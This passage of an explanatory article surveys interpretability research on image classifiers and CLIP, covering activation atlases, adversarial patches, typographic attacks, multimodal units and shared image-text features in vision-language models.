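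Each cell also lists the classes it supports, estimated from how fast each logit rises with the activations. For a class atlas, Carter and colleagues kept only the activations that contribute to one class. The atlas for "fireboat" in mixed4d contains windows, cranes and water. The windows alone support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network has to combine them with other evidence to tell the two classes apart.

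The atlas of mixed4c also has a large region of people, although very few ImageNet classes are kinds of people. The cells in this region support classes of things that people hold or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". The network seems to use people as evidence for many objects, which makes the arms on the dumbbells less surprising.

An atlas can show only what appears in the sampled photographs, and averaging within a cell can hide a rare pattern. The layout also depends on the mapping program's settings. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that an atlas doesn't show how features combine, so "windows, crane and water" lists evidence without describing a circuit.

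### Noodles, baseballs and air tanks

Carter and colleagues used the atlases to find the evidence a network uses to distinguish similar classes. When they compared "frying pan" with "wok", they found that noodles were evidence for "wok". To test this, they pasted noodles into the corner of a frying-pan photograph. According to OpenAI, adding noodles fooled the network 45% of the time.

A class image could not have predicted this. For a choice between two classes, only the difference between a feature's two weights matters:

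$$z_{\text{wok}} - z_{\text{pan}} = \sum_i (w_{\text{wok},i} - w_{\text{pan},i})\, a_i + b_{\text{wok}} - b_{\text{pan}}$$

If noodles have a weight of 0.9 for "wok" and 0.5 for "frying pan", ascent would add noodles to both class images. Adding a noodle patch with an activation of 2 to a photograph would shift the comparison towards "wok" by 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. This would change the answer only if "frying pan" had led by less than 0.8, so a real cue may work on only some photographs.

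Other patches seem to have worked because they resembled part of the target object. The comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver" included a round, shiny, metallic shape that also supported "steam locomotive". The network apparently used the same detectors for parts of locomotives and for divers' air tanks, and pasting in something that resembled the shape could change the classification from "snorkel" to "scuba diver". Adding a small baseball to an image of a grey whale changed the classification to "great white shark", presumably because the ball's red stitching resembles white teeth in a pink mouth. With a larger baseball, the network classified the image as "baseball".

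The researchers then tested each of ten sample patches on 1,000 training photographs. The patches produced the intended class in about 40% of photographs, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. OpenAI reports that some patches based on shared detectors succeeded up to 93% of the time. Since any patch might work by covering part of the original object, the researchers also compared each one with a control patch of random noise.

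These tests are better evidence than the atlas images alone because they measure how the network's answer changes on real photographs. They are still selected examples from one network. Carter and colleagues noted that many comparisons don't reveal such a patch, and that patches designed by optimisation work far more reliably. Noodles are also a different kind of evidence from air tanks. The network has learned that noodles appear with woks, a correlation that has nothing to do with the shape of the pan. The baseball has no such connection with sharks, and it works because a detector responds similarly to both.

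### Class images of human tissue

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, March 2026) applied both methods to UNI, a modern vision transformer trained on microscope images of pathology slides. The researchers kept UNI's weights fixed and trained a final layer to sort images of colorectal tissue into nine classes, such as fat, muscle and tumour. Another version classified cancers from several organs.

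Four pathologists named the tissue in real images, class images and atlas images without conferring. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement *P*ₑ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Pathologists agreed with each other less about class images of colorectal tissue than about real scans, with a kappa of 0.31 compared with 0.75. If chance gave 20% agreement, these values would mean that two pathologists agreed on about 45% of the class images and 80% of the real scans. Some class images were still easy to name. The one for fat had large empty bubbles, and the one for lymphocytes had densely packed immune cells. The pathologists often disagreed about muscle and the connective tissue around tumours, which both look pink and fibrous under the stain.

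For atlases, agreement depended on how fine the labels were:

| Atlas | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Nine colorectal tissues | 0.58 |
| Cancers in the smallest set, broad groups | 0.82 |
| Cancers in the largest set, broad groups | 0.37 |
| Cancers in the largest set, subclasses | 0.11 |

Gustav and colleagues concluded that the overlap in the atlases reflects real similarity between the tissues, because pathologists also agree less about real images of similar cancers. This reasonably explains the differences between rows, but not the fall from 0.75 to 0.31. The tissues and labels were the same there and only the images had changed, so something about maximising a logit made the images harder to name.

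The colorectal atlas, at 0.58, was between the real scans and the class images. Its images came from averaged activations from real tissue, so we would expect them to be more typical than images made to maximise a score. The comparison is loose, because the atlas used the 14th of the transformer's 24 layers, while the class images used the final scores. The pathologists' agreement also measures whether people see the same thing in an image, not whether the network uses it. The researchers make this distinction and recommend treating the images as exploratory summaries.

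### An average, a set of examples or a list of cues

Psychologists have long debated whether people store a category as an average example, called a prototype, or as a set of remembered examples. A classifier could in principle do either, or it could store only a weighting of cues that distinguish the category from others. The dumbbells show how these accounts differ.

Suppose every dumbbell photograph has a plates value of 1, and an arm value of 1 in 40% of photographs and 0 in the rest. The average photograph then has an arm value of 0.4. On the first account, the score is minus the squared distance from this average. On the second, it is the average similarity to the remembered photographs, where similarity falls off with distance *d* as $e^{-4d^2}$. On the third, it is the logit with weights of 2.0 and 1.2:

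| Image | Average | Remembered examples | Weighted cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates, no arm | −0.16 | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| Plates, arm at 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 2.48 |
| Plates, one arm | −0.36 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Plates, arms at three times the normal value | −6.76 | 0.00 | 5.60 |

If the network represents a category as an average, the best image of a dumbbell should include a faint arm. If it relies on remembered examples, the image should match the most common kind of photograph, in this example a dumbbell alone. If it adds up weighted cues, the image should contain as many arms as the search can fit in. The 2015 dumbbell images look most like the third prediction, but they can't settle the question, because all three accounts would predict an arm if nearly every photograph had included one.

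The variety within a class is evidence that the network doesn't represent the class as a single average. An average of a shopfront and a row of vegetables would resemble neither, yet photographs of both score highly for the same class. Remembered examples would easily explain this, but a network like InceptionV1 has only about six weights per training photograph, far too few to store the pixels of its whole training set. It might still memorise some unusual examples, or something abstracted from groups of examples.

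Fooling images are harder to reconcile with either account. An orange and blue pattern is far from the average starfish and from every photograph of one, so both accounts predict a low score. The third account, a weighting of cues, predicts that a pattern can score highly if it contains enough of the right cues, and that repeating them helps. The noodles fit all three accounts, since woks with noodles were probably common in training. The baseball favours the cue account, because a whale beside a baseball resembles no photograph of a shark. The finding that deleting a few units can almost abolish recognition of a single class also favours it.

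A weighting of cues can nevertheless contain an average. Write *a* for the final features of an image and *μ*ₖ for their average over class *k*. Then

$$-\lVert a - \mu_k \rVert^2 = 2\mu_k \cdot a - \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. A final layer with weights 2*μ*ₖ and a constant of −‖*μ*ₖ‖² therefore always gives the highest score to the class with the nearest average, although its logits are weighted sums. We can't tell from a network's predictions alone whether its weights came from averages. Softmax also cancels the last term, so even a nearest-average classifier could classify a fooling image with high confidence. The evidence therefore rules out a score that measures how typical an image is, but it doesn't rule out that training produces weights close to the class averages.

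### Recognisable images from robust classifiers

Two lines of work suggest that some classifiers store much more than a few distinguishing cues. If a network stored only those cues, no search could recover a whole object from it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples. Ordinary training reduces the loss on each photograph. Robust training reduces the loss after the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to it:

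$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

An adversary can use a tiny change to erase a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, so the network learns not to depend on it. The network can still use a zebra's stripes, because removing them takes a large change.

With this classifier, ascent on a class score produced recognisable animals and objects without a smoothness penalty or an image generator. The researchers showed randomly chosen results, which are more convincing than a selection of the best. The same procedure added stripes to horses and turned rough sketches of animals into something like photographs. A later paper, *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), also describes how changing an image to raise a robust classifier's score for a class adds meaningful features of that class.

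Each search began from a random image with the average colours and layout of its class, so the blue of the sea or the green of a lawn didn't have to come from the classifier. Two automatic measures of image quality disagreed about the results. The images scored 259.0 on the Inception Score, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The second measure compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. On it, the images scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explained that the Inception Score was inflated because their images are essentially adversarial examples that also work on other classifiers.

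This is strong evidence about robust networks but weaker evidence about ordinary ones. The robust ResNet-50 was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so it did not use some cues that ordinary classifiers use successfully. Robust training also doesn't guarantee that the remaining cues belong to the object. With a different limit on the adversary's changes, the horse and zebra classifier relied too heavily on backgrounds. An image of a zebra can therefore look right because the training blocked one kind of shortcut, even though others remain.

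### Recognisable images from CLIP

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognisable pictures from CLIP models without any robust training. Their target was the match between an image and a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". They built each image *I* by adding up layers *P*ᵣ of different resolutions, from a single colour for the whole picture to 224 × 224 separate pixels, and changed all of them at once:

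$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The tanh function keeps the pixels within the valid range. Summing the layers favours broad patterns. In a simplified example without tanh, two pixels each have their own layer and also share a coarse one, and the step size is 0.1. If the gradient is (1, 1), which makes both pixels lighter, each pixel's own layer moves by 0.1 and the shared layer by 0.2, so each pixel moves by 0.3. If the gradient is (1, −1), as in fine noise, the two contributions to the shared layer cancel and each pixel moves by only 0.1.

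In one comparison, changing the pixels directly produced noise. Randomly shifting the image, adding noise and averaging over three CLIP models produced some structure, and the full method produced a coherent picture. The researchers also recovered the main content and style of a photograph from the 512 numbers CLIP had reduced it to.

The mixture of resolutions makes the pictures smooth but contains no information about volcanoes, so the shape of the mountain and the plume of ash must come from CLIP, which was not trained to draw. The same argument holds for any constraint general enough to apply to every image. These pictures are therefore better evidence of stored appearance than pictures from a trained generator.

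Fort and Whitaker's evidence is narrower than their conclusion that the seeds of image generation are hidden in all discriminative models. They showed selected pictures without measuring how often the method succeeds, and some CLIP models gave particularly bad results for no obvious reason. CLIP also learned from captions, which can describe a whole scene, while an ImageNet classifier needs only enough information to choose among 1,000 labels.

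The two results require a change to the cue-based account. If the features being weighted include the shape of a mountain or the arrangement of an animal's body, a list of cues can amount to detailed knowledge of appearance. An image can still score highly without having all of them. Fort and Whitaker's diagram places recognisable pictures and noise in the same region, where both match the caption, and the constraints on the search determine which it reaches.

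For many pictures, they subtracted the match with the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because the search could otherwise get a high score from CLIP by writing the caption's content into the picture. A picture of the word "volcano" can match the caption without containing a volcano.

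## Units that respond to an idea in photographs, drawings and words

Some units in CLIP's image network respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and written words. Fort and Whitaker had to keep this kind of writing out of their pictures. The written word "spider" looks nothing like a spider, so a unit that responds to both covers far more visual variation than one that recognises a dog's head from either side.

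### Training on captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 pairs, and the task was to find the right text for every image and the right image for every text. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image *i* and text *j*, and there are *N* pairs, the loss is

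$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The temperature τ starts at 0.07 and changes during training. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.16 with the only other caption. The gap of 0.14, divided by 0.07, is 2, so the right caption gets a probability of 88%. Training raises this probability by moving the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart.

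No ImageNet class covers a film still, a comic-book page and a toy that all show Spider-Man, so training on ImageNet's labels doesn't push a network to represent them similarly. But their captions probably all contain his name. The text encoder will tend to give those captions similar vectors, and training then pushes the image encoder to give the three images similar vectors too.

Labels can also group different things together. ImageNet, for example, has a single label for all traffic and street signs. Radford and colleagues suggested that this could help explain why CLIP's features beat those of the best ImageNet network by 14.7 percentage points at identifying German traffic signs.

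ImageNet classifiers do much worse on seven other image collections, including one of sketches, than on ImageNet itself. CLIP narrowed this gap by up to 75%. Fitting a classifier to ImageNet's labels using CLIP's features raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on the other collections. The classifier had apparently learned from the labels to use cues that helped mainly on ImageNet.

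This doesn't prove that captions produce more general features, because CLIP's training data were also much larger and more varied, as Radford and colleagues acknowledged. CLIP's tolerance also has limits. It recognised only 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits, fewer than a simple classifier working on raw pixels did. The researchers found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data.

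### Steering an optimised image towards a theme

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models. For each unit, they looked at images optimised to activate it, and at the natural images and pictures of English words that activated it most. They judged 76% of 50 sampled units interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% not yet interpretable.

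An ordinary optimised image of a unit that responds to faces, logos and words may show only one of these or an unreadable mixture. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the search towards one theme, or "facet", at a time:

1. Collect images of the theme, such as faces, along with ordinary images.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell them apart from the activations of an earlier layer, and keep its weights *w*.
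3. Search for the image *x* that maximises the unit's activation plus a term for the theme:

$$f(g(x)) + w \cdot \big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the list of earlier activations, *f* computes the chosen unit's activation from them, and the gradient ∇*f* gives the effect of each earlier activation on that unit. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Suppose the face classifier gives eyes and hair a weight of 3 each, but only eyes affect the chosen unit. Multiplying by the gradient reduces hair's contribution to 3 × 0 = 0, so the theme term no longer rewards adding hair to the image. The steered image should therefore emphasise the parts of a face that matter to the unit. It can't show how often the unit responds to faces, because the researcher steered the search towards a face.

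### Spider-Man, regions and public figures

Unit 244 in the CLIP model RN50-x4 responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the printed word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with unit 483 of InceptionV1, which responds to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

Region units respond to a region's place names, buildings, clothing and wildlife, and to the faces of people common there. Many also respond to the relevant area on an unlabelled world map. Goh and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the units were regional by a conservative definition and up to 8% by a looser one.

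For the unit that responds most to Donald Trump, Nick Cammarata labelled about 650 images from across its activation range without seeing their activations. Among images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its values before the ReLU step were negative for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr.

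The 90% figure is the share of the unit's very strong activations that concern Trump, so it could be high even if the unit responds weakly to many photographs of him. To address this, Goh and colleagues also used an image search to find photographs of named people giving speeches, and measured the unit's response to them.

One East Africa unit responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium-strength activations, which are far more common, mostly tracked the ethnicity of people in the picture. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would miss this association.

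Other units are general in that they cover many classes. A simple classifier using an average of only three CLIP units per class put the right ImageNet class in its top five 56.4% of the time. It shared units for birds, dogs and string instruments between related classes, although CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's hierarchy.

### Emotions as sums of units

CLIP has dozens of units for emotions, but English has many more words for them. Goh and colleagues found that combinations of units account for some of the rest. They approximated the match between an image and a text as

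$$\text{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}} \rVert\, \lVert x_{\text{text}} \rVert}$$

where *x*_img holds the image units' activations, *x*_text is the text's vector and *W* is a table of weights. For a phrase such as "I am feeling jealous", the product *Wx*_text gives every image unit a weight. They then searched for the few units that best distinguished each emotion from the others:

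| Emotion | Combination of image units |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |

To test the weights, the researchers raised the activation of the most important unit in each sum while the network processed a blank image, and the score for the corresponding emotion word rose. This confirms that the unit contributes to the match, but it doesn't test the whole sum. The researchers also removed some units from the sums by hand, which partly explains why the equations look tidy.

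The formula divides by the length of the activation vector, which favours combinations. If "success" and "grumpy" both have a weight of 1, and the text embedding's length is also 1, an image that activates only "success" at 2 scores 2/2 = 1. An image that activates each unit at 1 scores 2/√2, or about 1.41. Extra activation of one unit therefore can't make up for the absence of the other as easily as it can in an ImageNet logit.

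### Comparison with human concept cells

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported cells that responded to particular people, which they had recorded through electrodes deep in the brains of epilepsy patients. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name. It responded even when she was masked as Catwoman, according to *An extension of the localist representation theory*. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that another cell responded to seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places.

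Human concept cells, like CLIP's units, can also respond to people associated with the person they represent. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's *Friends* co-star, even when Aniston wasn't in the picture. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with her former husband, Brad Pitt. So the fact that CLIP's units respond to associated people doesn't by itself show that they differ from human concept cells.

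In people, too, a unit that responds to a picture of something doesn't always respond to its written name. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 human units each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Only 86 of them (27%) also responded to the written name of what was in that picture.

Some of the human cells respond to spoken names, while CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels. The human cells are in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, and CLIP's units are near the end of an image-processing network. Similar responses don't show that the two systems learn or use an idea in the same way.

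### A concept or things that share captions

A unit that responds to Spider-Man in several forms might represent the character, or it might track whatever tends to appear in captions with the word "spider". Its response to spiders as well fits the second explanation, because spiders and superheroes are different kinds of thing. But Spider-Man's costume has webs and a spider emblem, so the two could also share visual features.

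Goh and colleagues found one unit that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, a mixture that is hard to explain by appearance. They suggested that such "conjoined" units start with a superficial overlap, here in spelling, and then spread to different subjects. Cammarata later proposed a similar explanation for polysemantic units in general. Goh and colleagues also compared CLIP's units to topic features in language models, which respond to related words and subjects, and warned that calling CLIP's units "concept neurons" might encourage people to read too much into them.

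CLIP's mistakes with labelled objects provide further evidence. Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the chosen class became the top answer:

| Printed text | Chosen class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

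The text changed only 7 to 8.4% of the pixels. The researchers had searched for words likely to work, so these are not typical success rates. But *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which written labels reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

The classifier is using associations, not just matching printed class names, because "meow" and "$$$" are not names for a Siamese cat or a piggy bank. This fits the caption explanation well, but a unit could still represent a concept. Even if a unit represented money in general, the classifier could misclassify an image because the score doesn't distinguish a written reference to money from an object that holds it.

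Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, found a likely source of CLIP's response to writing. In LAION-2B, a dataset of about two billion captioned images, 54.6% of the images contained text, and in about 61% of those, the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly. The dataset's makers had used CLIP to select the image-caption pairs, which probably increased these shares. CC12M, a dataset built without CLIP, had less text and less repetition, though both were still common.

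Lin and colleagues then trained small CLIP models on different sets of three million pairs. The figures are for models with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 20.4% |
| Images without text | 22.8% |
| Images with text that the caption does not repeat | 19.3% |
| Images with text that includes every word of the caption | 1.2% |

Lin and colleagues found that writing in the training images did little harm unless the captions repeated it. When a caption only repeats the printed words, a network can match it to the image without recognising any object. This is good evidence that a network can learn to respond to writing from its training data without forming a general idea of the subject. But they tested whole models, not individual units like the one for Spider-Man.

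A researcher could separate the two readings for that unit by replacing "Spider-Man" with an invented name in every caption, covering the name in the images, and retraining CLIP. If a single unit still responded to spiders and the hero, the link would probably come from his appearance. If different units responded to each, the shared word had linked them. A second test would remove only the captions that repeat printed text. A unit that represents the character should still respond to photographs and drawings of him, even if it no longer responds to his printed name.

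### Removing the response to writing

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) located where information about writing enters CLIP's summary of an image. They studied versions of CLIP with vision transformers, which collect this summary in a list of numbers called the class token. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify either the object or a misleading word printed on the picture. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was low in early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network, until the classifier identified more than 99% of the words.

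A few attention heads in those later layers focused on the written part of the image. Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by this focus and switched off their contributions to the class token one at a time, keeping a head switched off only if this made the model more resistant to misleading words. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads in this way. This raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 22 percentage points on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point.

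CLIP can therefore lose much of its response to writing and still recognise objects. This suggests that written words reach the summary partly by a separate route, which would explain how a late unit can respond to both a thing and its name. Joseph and colleagues also reduced the effect of misleading words by suppressing sparse autoencoder features. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that the search used in *Dyslexify* becomes less reliable in deeper models, and presents a method for finding the relevant heads without labelled examples.

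### Features shared between images and language

Many newer systems pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP as its encoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a love poem, and increased the activation of a CLIP feature for pencils. As they increased it further, the poem became more about pencils, until it mentioned nothing else. This shows that an image feature can change what the language model writes, but not that the language model uses the same feature when it reads the word "pencil".

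*Through the LENS* (2026) comes closer to testing a shared feature. The researchers grouped activations in LLaVA's eighth layer into clusters, some found mainly in text and others mainly in images. They then moved activations from one kind of input towards the centre of a cluster found mainly in the other. The resulting text was scored from 0 to 2 for fluency and how well it matched the concept. Moving image activations towards text clusters scored 1.244, close to the result for image clusters. Moving text activations towards image clusters scored 0.921. Activations from one kind of input can therefore be moved towards concepts found mainly in the other, though this works less well from text to images.

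Studies differ on the layer where representations of pictures and words align, partly because they measure different things. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) optimises an image until its activations match those of a word such as "Jupiter". The optimised images resembled the named things from the language model's first layer onwards. The image encoder has already processed the whole picture before that layer, so the alignment is early only within the language model.

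*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) tests where the language model uses image information. When researchers made the image activations skip the first six layers, performance stayed above 90% of normal. Experiments that blocked the flow of information from image to text indicated that most of the exchange happens in the middle layers. An image's activations can therefore resemble a word's in the first layer even if the model combines image and text mainly in later layers.

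The interventions are evidence that the networks link images and words, but not that all their features are shared between the two. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that concepts extracted from CLIP-like models tend to be active only for images or only for text, even though training aligns the two. The extraction method may split some shared concepts in two, so this result doesn't prove that the network itself represents them separately.

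Single units don't explain everything CLIP recognises. Goh and colleagues noted that CLIP recognises most people through combinations of units, not a dedicated unit for each person. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but its researchers found no San Francisco unit. They also couldn't explain the recognition as a simple sum of units such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies along a direction in activation space or on a more complicated surface.
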